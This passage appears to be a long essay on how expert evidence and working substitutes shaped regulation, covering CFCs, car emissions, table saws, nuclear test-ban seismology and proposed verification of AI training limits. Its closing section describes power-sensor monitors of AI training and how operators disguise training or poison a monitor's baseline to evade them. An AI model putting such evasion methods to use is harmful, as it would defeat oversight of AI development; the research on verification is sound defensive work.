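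Procedure can't remove such choices, but it can limit the damage. The IPCC requires authors to answer every comment, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient study quietly. Reviewers who are critics can catch slanted wording, and the AI report's reviewers included civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A fixed scale of confidence stops an author from calling a weak finding "clear". These rules work best against bias in how a question is answered. Reducing bias in the choice of questions needs something more like the Nebraska arrangement, in which people who disagree about the policy draw up the list of questions together.

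The objection to expert panels advocating a policy is also weaker when everybody shares a goal. The MAUD Committee recommended a bomb outright, and nobody in the British government objected to its advocacy, because Britain was at war and feared that Germany was building one.

### What an AI could do without knowing its readers

A human-blind AI could have calculated the critical mass of uranium-235, as Frisch and Peierls did, because it depends only on physics. It could also have done much of the MAUD Committee's work, including the blast calculations and the design of the separation plant. It could have estimated how much steel and electricity the plant needed, though people would have had to supply wages and prices.

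An AI system could do most of the work of weighing conflicting studies. It could rerun analyses, find errors and work out which measurement would settle a dispute. It couldn't suspect a study because of who had paid for it, or notice that a field had avoided an awkward question. It could state its confidence as a number, as AlphaFold does, but putting that number into words a minister won't misread requires knowing how ministers make such mistakes.

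People would have to choose the questions for a human-blind AI, as they do for blind tests. The computer model of the Nebraska aquifer also contained no information about people, and it was useful because farmers and officials chose what it calculated. The AI could be used the same way. Any advocacy would then lie mostly in the questions people asked and in how they reported the answers, where others could see it and object.

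The work in an IPCC approval session divides in a similar way. When a delegate proposes new wording, a human-blind AI could perhaps judge whether it still fits the evidence, as the report's authors do now. But it would not know why Saudi Arabia objected to Finland's sentence, or what wording both countries might accept.

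## When a working substitute makes regulation possible

Expert panels influence policy mainly by making officials more certain that a harm is real, while inventors can influence it by making the harm cheaper to prevent. A human-blind AI is better suited to inventing, since it might design a new refrigerant but can't reassure a committee.

A simple rule puts belief and cost on the same scale. A government acts when

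p × D > C

Here p is the probability the government gives to the harm being real, D is the damage it would avoid by acting, and C is the cost of acting. It acts only if p is above C/D. Suppose that D is 100 and C is 40, in any unit. Then p must be above 0.4. If somebody invents a substitute that cuts C to 10, p only has to be above 0.1. The table uses invented figures to follow an official who starts with p at 0.25.

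| | p | D | C | p × D | Does she act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 100 | 40 | 25 | No |
| After better evidence | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 50 | Yes |
| After a cheap substitute | 0.25 | 100 | 10 | 25 | Yes |
| After a cheap substitute that prevents only 30% of the damage | 0.25 | 30 | 10 | 7.5 | No |

With the cheap substitute, the regulator acts even though she has learned nothing new about the harm. Her decision is also harder to overturn. If critics of the science persuade her to lower her estimate of the probability of harm from 0.25 to 0.15, she still acts, because the expected harm of 15 exceeds the cost of 10.

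The rule leaves out who bears the cost. It treats a government as one person who pays for everything and enjoys all the benefits, but three companies that stand to lose 10 between them will usually lobby harder than millions of people who stand to gain 25. It also treats C as known, but officials get much of their information about costs from the companies that would have to pay, and a substitute is often only a promise when officials have to decide.

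### The chemicals DuPont had shelved

Replacing CFCs was much cheaper in some products than in others. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies followed (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997). The federal ban of 1978 cost little because other propellants already existed. The CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners had no easy replacement.

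DuPont had begun looking for a substitute for CFCs in the mid-1970s. Its chemists identified several candidates and published their findings in 1980, but the company then stopped funding the work. The National Academy of Sciences had lowered its forecast of ozone loss to 2–4%, the Reagan administration was reluctant to regulate, and customers wouldn't pay more for a substitute while they could still buy CFCs. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". So C stayed high partly because no government had acted.

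In June 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. That September Joseph Glas, who ran the division that made CFCs, wrote in a position statement for DuPont that neither the market nor regulators had given anyone a reason to commercialise the alternatives. He said that with the right incentives, companies could introduce them in volume in "roughly five years". He still saw no immediate danger from existing emissions, but he now supported a worldwide limit on them. Officials could now expect regulation to cost less, although DuPont had invented very little since 1980.

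Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont was mostly following its commercial interests. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with low profits. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the engineering skill or the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to make them. Only a government could create that market, by making CFCs scarce. Buyers had little reason to resist, since the chemical was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. DuPont also feared that the United States would otherwise impose stricter rules of its own.

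In February 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its 1970s promise to stop making CFCs if research showed that they threatened health. Heckert replied on 4 March that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month, after the Ozone Trends Panel had blamed CFCs for ozone loss, he told the senators that DuPont would stop production altogether but gave no date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. A company manager testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Even if that is true, DuPont had been moving towards substitutes for almost two years.

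The letter of 4 March also casts doubt on Smith (1998), which describes DuPont as lobbying for a stronger treaty from 1986 to 1988. For most of that time, DuPont seems to have wanted only a limit.

### What the treaty's technical panels found

DuPont would have liked 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, but the governments that had signed the Montreal Protocol didn't have to rely on the company to judge how long the change would take. In October 1988, UNEP's *Executive Summaries of the Presentations* (1988) reported what engineers from universities and companies such as Philips had told a United Nations workshop about cutting CFCs in large, medium and small cooling equipment. The treaty's first technology panel concluded in 1989 that countries could cut their use of the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. In 1990, governments agreed to end that use by 2000.

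The panels and their committees included many engineers from companies that used CFCs, who knew what worked in their own factories and had no CFC sales to protect. Their reports repeatedly found that users could replace CFCs sooner or more cheaply than industry had said. In his 2003 history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, the political scientist Edward Parson gives them much of the credit for the treaty's later cuts.

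The electronics industry is the best example. It cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113, which was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. DuPont planned to sell manufacturers a replacement, but instead of waiting for it, they switched to water-based cleaning or changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. In 1988 the makers of foam food packaging, about a third of which was made with CFCs, also agreed to stop using them, according to the EPA's *Benefits of the CFC Phaseout*.

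CFCs were harder to replace in some uses. Makers of asthma inhalers kept using them under exemptions for years after rich countries had stopped making them for other purposes. But overall, demand for the two main CFCs fell even faster than DuPont had expected. Estimates of C that come only from producers are likely to be too high, partly because producers think of replacing their chemical with another chemical, while their customers may find they can do without one.

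### Whether the substitutes or the treaty came first

In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, the economist Eugenie Dugoua (2025) concludes that the Montreal Protocol triggered almost all of the research on substitutes for CFCs. She compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that have similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. An earlier version of the paper reports that after the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500%. Many people believe instead that the treaty succeeded because substitutes were already available. That would fit some game theorists' prediction that countries sign environmental agreements only when these cost them little.

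Patents may exaggerate the change, because a company has little reason to patent a chemical that nobody will buy. The articles are better evidence, and so is how far the leading substitute had been developed. In 1988 DuPont was relying heavily on a compound called 134a to replace CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners, but the compound still needed at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. By the end of 1989 the company's researchers had filed 20 patents on new refrigerants, and the first products went on sale in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*.

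Dugoua is probably right about the products, but the treaty also depended on earlier research. Chemists had identified promising molecules by 1980, which made DuPont's five-year promise believable in 1986. The promise made a modest treaty acceptable, the treaty created a market, and the products developed for that market made a complete ban affordable.

### Honda and the 1975 emission standards

American car-exhaust rules are a clearer case of regulation coming before the technology. In 1967 the health secretary complained that progress on cleaner engines had "tended to meander along" until regulation sped it up. Two years later the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay emission controls. At the end of 1970 Congress required 1975 cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than 1970 cars. It didn't specify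 a technology, and nobody had a car that complied. If the carmakers could show that they had tried in good faith and that the technology wasn't available, the EPA could give them one extra year.

Honda, which had only recently started making cars, did what the big American companies said they couldn't. Its engineers had been studying exhaust since the mid-1960s with exports to the United States in mind. Their CVCC engine has a small extra chamber beside each cylinder. A spark lights a fuel-rich mixture in the small chamber, and the flame shoots into the cylinder and burns a mixture with much more air than usual. The fuel burns more completely, so the car doesn't need a catalytic converter to clean the exhaust. In December 1972 the EPA tested three cars with the engine, one of which had already run 50,000 miles, and all three passed. The cars were Nissans because Honda had none big enough,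 according to Honda's *The CVCC Engine*. Time's *Honda Comes Clean* reported that Honda told the EPA it no longer wanted the extra year.

The other carmakers still got their delay. The EPA had refused one in May 1972, and the companies sued. In February 1973, the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the agency in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. Only one of the roughly 500 test cars in the EPA's evidence had met the standards, and the agency had predicted success by adjusting the results for the rest. The judges also weighed the risks of a wrong decision. Wrongly refusing a delay might shut down production in an industry on which about one American job in seven depended, while granting a needless one would make the air only slightly dirtier for a while, since 1974 cars were already much cleaner than older ones.

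This reasoning is the decision rule with the doubt moved from D to C. Let q be the chance that the carmakers really can't comply, F the cost of wrongly refusing a delay and G the cost of a needless one. The EPA should grant the delay when

q × F > (1 − q) × G

The judges gave no numbers, but if F is 20 and G is 1, the EPA should grant the delay when q is above 1/21, or about 5%. Honda's three cars lowered q, but not below 5%, because they did not show that Detroit could make ten million cars like them.

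An EPA official, George Allen, had argued that refusing was the safer mistake because the agency could relax the standards later. The judges answered that a late change would hurt whichever company had prepared best, probably Ford, which would be selling cleaner cars that drove worse while its rivals sold the old kind.

The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) contains the new decision that William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, announced on 11 April 1973. He agreed that the Hondas had met the standards "with ease" and that the engine looked like superior technology. But the other carmakers would have needed well over five years to convert their factories, so most 1975 cars would have to use catalytic converters on ordinary engines. His staff estimated that General Motors could meet the standards with at least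 93% of its sales, Ford with 55% and Chrysler with none. The carmakers also warned of production-line breakdowns. Ruckelshaus said he might have discounted this, but some makers of catalyst parts gave the same warning, even though a delay would reduce their sales.

He granted the one-year delay, but required converters on 1975 cars sold in California, about a tenth of the market, and set interim limits elsewhere at half of what 1974 cars could emit. He thought strict standards were the best test of Honda's engine, since competitors would then have to copy it or lose sales. Carmakers were angry anyway, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader called the decision a "capitulation to the domestic auto industry", Time reported.

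The carmakers soon asked for more time, and Congress put off the full standards for hydrocarbons until 1980 and for carbon monoxide until 1981. But most new American cars had converters from 1975 on. Honda licensed its engine to Toyota, Ford, Chrysler and Isuzu, but converters prevailed because carmakers could add them to the engines they already built. Honda's engine probably mattered most because it rebutted the claim that nobody could meet the standards, though it was much weaker evidence that every carmaker could meet them by 1975.

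### The table saw and the hot dog

Some demonstrations need almost no explanation. In 1999 Stephen Gass, an American patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a table saw whose blade stops when it touches skin. The blade carries a weak electrical signal, which changes when a finger touches the metal because flesh conducts electricity much better than dry wood. A spring then drives a block of aluminium into the teeth, stopping the blade within a few thousandths of a second. Gass showed this to toolmakers and television crews by pushing a hot dog into the spinning blade, which left only a nick.

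Gass offered the big toolmakers licences, but none completed a deal, so he founded SawStop to make the saws. In 2003 he and his partners petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such a system on all table saws. In 2006 the commissioners voted to start work on a rule, then lost their quorum. They formally began the rulemaking in October 2011, according to the notice from CPSC (2025).

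In 2017 CPSC proposed a test in which a probe standing in for a finger moves towards the blade at one metre per second. A saw would pass if it cut the probe no deeper than 3.5 millimetres, which gives it about 3.5 thousandths of a second to react. Like the car standards, the test specified a result and let manufacturers choose the method.

The toolmakers' trade association opposed the rule throughout, saying that the brake would make cheap saws much more expensive and that the rule would give a monopoly to Gass, who held dozens of patents. The patents were a real obstacle, and when Bosch launched a saw with a different mechanism, SawStop won an order blocking its import. In 2024 SawStop promised to open one of its main patents to everyone once a rule took effect. That January the SBA Office of Advocacy, which speaks for small firms inside the federal government, criticised the commission's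 estimate of the effect on small businesses in *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024).

In August 2025 the commission abandoned its proposed table saw rule, which it formally withdrew in September. Its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said in a CPSC statement that it would not make rules that "diminish consumer choice or hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". The statement covered several withdrawn rules, but the remark about foreign competitors fits SawStop, which a German company has owned since 2017. Consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty", according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles*. Buyers can still choose a SawStop, but no federal rule requires the technology, and the commission would have to publish a new proposal to revive the rule.

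The decision rule predicts the wrong result here. Nobody doubted that table saws cut off fingers, so p was close to 1. In 2017 the commission estimated that its proposal would have yearly benefits of roughly $1 billion to $2.5 billion and costs of no more than about $350 million. Even with the lowest benefits and the highest costs, p × D was nearly three times C.

### When a working alternative changed the rules

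A working substitute helped most when the companies able to block a rule expected to profit from it. DuPont could sell the new refrigerants, and it won over its customers and eventually its European rivals. Saw makers would have had to license a competitor's patented brake or design around the patents, and every saw they had sold without a brake would have looked more dangerous to a jury. Carmakers were somewhere in between. They didn't want catalytic converters, but they could buy them from suppliers and pass on the cost. The EPA expected the emission controls on a 1975 car with a converter to cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model.

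The industry also had to be able to make the alternative in time. DuPont estimated that substitutes would take five years, which fitted a treaty that spread its cuts over a decade. Honda's engine worked, but its competitors couldn't have built enough of them by 1975.

What would happen if officials did nothing mattered at least as much. Congress had already written the 1975 limits into law, so the carmakers had to prove that they couldn't comply, and even then they could win only a one-year delay. DuPont faced the threat of American rules if the treaty talks failed. The toolmakers only had to wait, because without a new rule they could keep selling their existing saws.

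Three cases can't prove any of this, and the CFC and car cases are famous partly because the rules did change. But they suggest what people would have to add to an invention by a human-blind AI. The AI could design a saw brake or a refrigerant without knowing that toolmakers exist. Its owners would have to decide whether to charge for the design, and giving it away would remove the complaint about monopoly. They would also need legislators willing to set a deadline before every company was ready to meet it.

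## How detection technology made nuclear test bans possible

A government can enforce rules for cleaner cars at home by testing the cars itself. But if it agrees to stop testing nuclear weapons, it has to know whether its rivals have stopped too, and they won't let its inspectors go wherever they like. Verification, or checking that each party is keeping the agreement, therefore depended on instruments that could detect a nuclear explosion from far away. American aircraft detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by collecting its radioactive dust. An explosion deep underground may release no dust, but it shakes the ground.

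### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

A seismometer records the movement of the ground beneath it. The first waves to arrive, called P waves, squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. S waves arrive later and shake the rock from side to side. Slower waves that travel along the surface arrive last.

An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first movement at every seismic station is a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which pushes rock in some directions and pulls it in others. Time magazine reported that stations in Japan, Sweden, Finland and Alaska all recorded the outward push from Gnome, a small American test in New Mexico in 1961. But background noise easily hides the first movement of a small event.

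Seismologists also distinguish earthquakes from explosions by comparing two magnitudes, one based on P waves (mb) and one based on surface waves. Sliding rock makes strong surface waves, so an earthquake's surface-wave magnitude is usually much larger than that of an explosion with the same mb. A deep source also points to an earthquake, since nobody can bury a bomb 20 kilometres down.

A case from 1986 shows why it helps to have many stations. On 1 August, a disturbance occurred near the Soviet test sites on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic region with few earthquakes, when the Soviet Union claimed to have stopped testing. Peter Smith reported in *Geosciences* that regional records did not settle whether it was a nuclear test, but records from distant stations showed it was an earthquake.

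### From magnitude to yield

Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so one extra unit means ten times as much ground movement. For explosions in hard rock at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give the standard relation:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Y is the yield, the energy released, in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45. The logarithm of 150 is 2.18, so a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45 + 1.63 = 6.08. The hotter rock beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the waves, so the relation there is mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y.

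A tester can muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large cavity. The blast spreads out before it reaches the walls, so the walls spring back instead of cracking, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. If the cavity makes the ground movement 70 times smaller, the seismic magnitude falls by log₁₀ 70, or about 1.85.

| Yield | Semipalatinsk | Nevada | Semipalatinsk, muffled 70 times |
|---|---|---|---|
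| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 3.92 | about 2.6 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.97 | 4.49 | about 3.1 |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 5.68 | about 4.2 |

Secret muffled tests are realistic only up to a few kilotons. In theory, a muffled 150-kiloton bomb would look like an ordinary half-kiloton explosion, but it would need a cavity about 270 metres across, even in salt, the easiest rock to hollow out.

Some mine and quarry blasts also have magnitudes between 3 and 3.5, the range where Khalturin and his colleagues place a fully muffled five-kiloton bomb. Countries use about five million tons of chemical explosive a year, and by the formula several industrial blasts an hour should fall in that range. Khalturin and his colleagues found that seismologists detect about a hundred times fewer. Miners usually fire many small charges in sequence, which shakes the ground far less than one big charge.

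### Rainier and the missing 2,000 miles

On 19 September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, its first fully contained underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton explosion. It announced the test in advance so that seismic stations could try to record it, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Rainier event*. The following March the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the country's bombs, reported that nobody had detected the explosion more than 250 miles away. The journalist I. F. Stone asked government seismologists at the Coast and Geodetic Survey and learned that a station in Alaska, about 2,300 miles away, had recorded it. The commission corrected its figure and called the original a mistake.

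The commission's leaders opposed a test ban, and a shorter detection range meant the Soviet Union would have had to accept more foreign stations. But the Alaskan record also made seismologists seem better at detecting tests than they were. They had found very small waves on it because they knew exactly when and where the bomb had gone off, which they wouldn't know about a secret test.

### The experts agree, and then the data change

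In July and August 1958, scientists from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out whether a test ban could be policed. They agreed on a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships. They thought it could identify most underground explosions of five kilotons or more, leaving 20 to 100 suspicious events a year that might need inspection. The day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty. Talks began on 31 October, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union soon stopped testing.

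The experts had very little evidence about underground explosions. The first relation between magnitude and yield was based on a series of chemical explosions and one underground nuclear explosion, according to *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions*. In October 1958 the United States fired several more bombs underground in Nevada, and they produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed. This meant that the signal from a five-kiloton bomb resembled that of a smaller earthquake than they had thought, and smaller earthquakes are much more common. In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviet delegation that the proposed network could identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. The Soviets saw this as going back on an agreement.

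The physicist Albert Latter then worked out the theory of muffling at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. He first estimated that muffling could reduce an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of about 300. The physicist Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, had to present the theory in Geneva. He later wrote that this embarrassed him because it implied that the Russians would cheat on a huge scale.

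Latter was right that muffling works, though he overestimated its effect. The United States exploded a 5.3-kiloton bomb in a Mississippi salt dome in 1964 as part of a programme to improve seismic detection, as *The Nuclear Testing Program* recounts. Two years later it fired a much smaller bomb in the cavity left by the first, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt.

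Each side also distrusted the other's data. In 1960 the Soviet delegation reported that a 660-ton chemical explosion in Central Asia had made as strong a signal as five kilotons would have under Rainier's conditions. Latter wrote that he did not accept this because the Russians had "not given any confirmatory details". Khalturin and his colleagues now find the claim understandable, since an explosion of the same size makes a stronger signal in that part of Asia than in Nevada. In 1960 nobody could check this without instruments in both countries.

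By 1963 the two sides were arguing about how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet Union had offered two or three, and the United States wanted seven. They and Britain settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without entering the others' territory. The treaty did not ban underground tests. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says that what scientists learned from the Rainier test provided a basis for the decision. Rainier showed that underground explosions could be detected and that weapons designers could keep working underground. The second finding probably did more to make the treaty acceptable, and the superpowers tested more bombs after the treaty than before it.

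### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had still not ratified this Threshold Test Ban Treaty when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union in the 1980s of probably breaking the limit. The accusation depended on how the geology of the Soviet test site affected seismic waves. A Soviet test of magnitude 6.08 would have had a yield of about 470 kilotons by the formula for the Nevada test site, but 150 by the formula for Semipalatinsk. Many seismologists thought the Soviets were complying, but they had no instruments near the site to prove it.

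A private American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, got seismic instruments into the Soviet Union. *Советско-американский проект* (Amramina and Pilipenko) reports that the group's head signed an agreement in Moscow on 28 May 1986 with Evgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Each side would have three stations near the other's test site. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) reports that American university scientists set up the first station on 9 July. They tested for background noise, chose granite sites, and drilled boreholes up to 100 metres deep to get away from surface noise. Private foundations paid most of the American costs.

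The stations measured how quiet the ground was and how well the local rock carried waves from earthquakes. They did not record Soviet nuclear tests, because the Soviet Union wasn't testing when they opened, and when it resumed in February 1987 it had the Americans switch them off during tests. That September the two sides set off chemical explosions for the stations to record. Two of them used 9 tons of explosive each and had magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, according to Khalturin and his colleagues. A muffled five-kiloton nuclear bomb would be expected to produce about the same signal.

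The project's political result was more important than its early data. Thomas Cochran, one of the organisers, hoped it would show that stations for monitoring a test ban could be set up, according to Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). American officials had assumed for decades that the Soviet Union would never allow this. Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that private organisations can achieve things that politicians cannot. That holds here only because Velikhov advised the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted a test ban. An AI that could design better seismometers but had no knowledge of people would not have identified Velikhov as the way into Kazakhstan.

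### The official experiment

The Reagan administration distrusted seismic estimates of yield and preferred a method that used a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments measure how fast it shortens. The speed of the shock, together with the properties of the rock, gives the yield to within about 30%.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists measured the American Kearsarge test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both sides also recorded the explosions with seismometers. For the first time, the Americans could compare their own close-up measurement of a Soviet explosion with its seismic magnitude, which let them correct for the effect of the local rock.

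In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed such measurements on large tests. The Senate approved the threshold treaty unanimously that September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev had signed it. The experiment probably deserves much of the credit, because it showed that the administration's chosen method worked on Soviet soil. But by then the treaty restrained very little, since the Soviet Union had carried out its last test that October and the United States would stop in 1992.

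### A warhead on the Black Sea

In July 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy tried the same approach on ship-based nuclear cruise missiles. The United States refused to limit these missiles, partly because it said nobody could tell them from conventional ones. Off Yalta, American scientists placed a gamma-ray detector on a launch tube aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. Within minutes they identified radiation from uranium-235 and plutonium. A Soviet team detected the warhead's neutrons from a helicopter tens of metres away.

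The detectors worked, but American policy didn't change. The experiment had tested one missile on a ship whose owners wanted the scientists to find it, and an uncooperative navy could have used shielding or kept its warheads elsewhere. The 1991 strategic arms treaty didn't limit sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles, and each side made a separate political declaration about them. Later that year Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would take these missiles off their ships, without any inspection. They did so mainly because the Cold War was ending, and the detector had little influence on the decision.

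### The full ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network, planned to have 337 stations and laboratories, detects vibrations in the ground, oceans and air, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Opponents said that the network would miss very small or muffled tests, a concern that better instruments could reduce. They also said that the United States might one day need to test its ageing weapons, which better instruments would not address.

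Seven years later, on 9 October 2006, North Korea exploded a bomb of less than a kiloton, giving the network an unplanned trial. The network was only a little over half built, but more than 20 of its seismic stations detected the explosion, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon from it. The Senate still didn't reconsider the treaty, which has never entered into force. It still needs ratification by nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

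The network may still have helped to discourage testing, as only North Korea is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998. But most of the other governments that had tested nuclear weapons had already stopped for their own reasons.

### Checking what AI chips are doing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval for training above 10²². Training gives a model its abilities, and for the most advanced models it takes thousands of specialised chips. Running a finished model, called inference, would remain legal, so inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference, much as seismologists distinguish nuclear tests from earthquakes.

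In tests on a single chip, a sensor on the power cable could distinguish AI training from other computing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. A program sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen before. Training is recognizable because the chip periodically updates the model, which changes the pattern of its electric current. When Gargiulo and Kulp disguised training as inference, the program still caught most of it, but one disguise often got through until they added a rule aimed at it.

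Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach in November. His monitor learned only what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, an operator who secretly trains a model while inspectors record the permitted work can teach the monitor to ignore training. The monitor then raises no alarms and seems to be working. Kimpson compares this with warhead inspection, where inspectors match a weapon against a template they must first know is genuine. He recommends supervising the recordings and regularly running known training to check that the monitor raises an alarm.

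Nobody has shown on a whole data centre that power use can reveal AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the rhythm of training, which makes power use rise and fall about once a second. In its simulations of a data centre, a simple power meter caught at least 96% of undisguised runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise it found hid most five-minute stretches, but over a full day the meter still caught 87% of runs disguised this way. The disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model. Other machinery with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

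Measuring how much computing took place is harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, reports that the energy used per operation varies, much as the seismic signal per kiloton varies with the rock. If an operator declares 100 operations that could each use between 1 and 1.4 units of energy, the inspector has to accept any total up to 140. If the declared operations use only 100 units, the operator can run 40 secret operations with the other 40. On real chips, a schedule designed to cheat hid work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity, and the theoretical worst case was over 100%. Under the tightest conditions, which include letting the inspector rerun the declared work, the limit on hidden work fell to about 6%.

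| Method | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Power sensor on a chip | Works on one chip in a laboratory, against a few disguises |
| Power meter on a data centre | Works in simulation |
| Estimating total computing from power | Weak alone, according to measurements on real chips |
| Tamper-proof processors that certify training | Proposed, needs research |
| Recording the data that passes between chips | Proposed, needs equipment and analysis that don't yet exist |
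| Whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying | Available now, but of uncertain effectiveness |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six such layers of checking and think each could eventually provide separate evidence. They expect determined governments to get around the technical layers until these have been researched and tested much more, including through deliberate attempts to break them. A power meter also cannot find a secret data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for the buildings, which is probably sensible while few companies make advanced chips.

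*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements, and that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. The new experiments fill only part of this gap. An electrical current sensor can show that a chip is training a model, but not whether the model is dangerous. Baker and his colleagues accept that choosing the right technical limits is a separate problem.

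The early figures should be treated with caution, since the 97% comes from one chip. The Geneva experts based their estimate on one nuclear explosion, and data from a few more overturned it within months. If the test-ban precedent applies, governments should try the sensors in each other's data centres before they negotiate numbers, just as seismologists tried theirs in Kazakhstan.

No government has announced such a trial. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, though President Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By mid-November the emergency channel was still not working, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported. Days later Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people should always be involved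 in major military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A power meter couldn't verify compliance, because a chip draws the same current whether or not an officer has approved a strike.

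## Rules agreed in advance to act on a result

A sensor may show that somebody has broken a limit, but people still have to decide what to do about it. They can decide before switching the sensor on by making an advance commitment, which is a rule for what they will do if a particular result occurs, adopted before they know the result. For example, before NIST had seen any ciphers, it committed to proposing the winner of its cipher competition as a federal standard.

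Under such a rule, a result comes as close as it can to changing policy on its own. People still argue about what the result would mean and what it would justify, but they do so beforehand, when it is less clear who will lose. After the result, the losers have to attack a rule they made or accepted, which is usually harder than disputing someone else's finding. How much harder depends on who is allowed to change the rule.

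### Reviewing the ozone treaty every four years

The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol expected the science to change, so they put a schedule of reviews into the treaty. Under Article 6, printed in UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the parties had to assess its limits in 1990 and then at least every four years. At least a year before each assessment they appoint panels of experts, who have a year to report. The parties can then change the limits by a procedure called adjustment, set out in Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*:

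1. The treaty's secretariat sends every party the proposed change at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change.
3. The United Nations notifies all the parties of the decision.
4. Six months later the change binds every party, including any that voted against it.

Few treaties bind governments to decisions they voted against. The 1946 whaling convention exempts any government that formally objects to a new catch limit, and Norway used this exemption to resume commercial whaling despite the 1982 ban.

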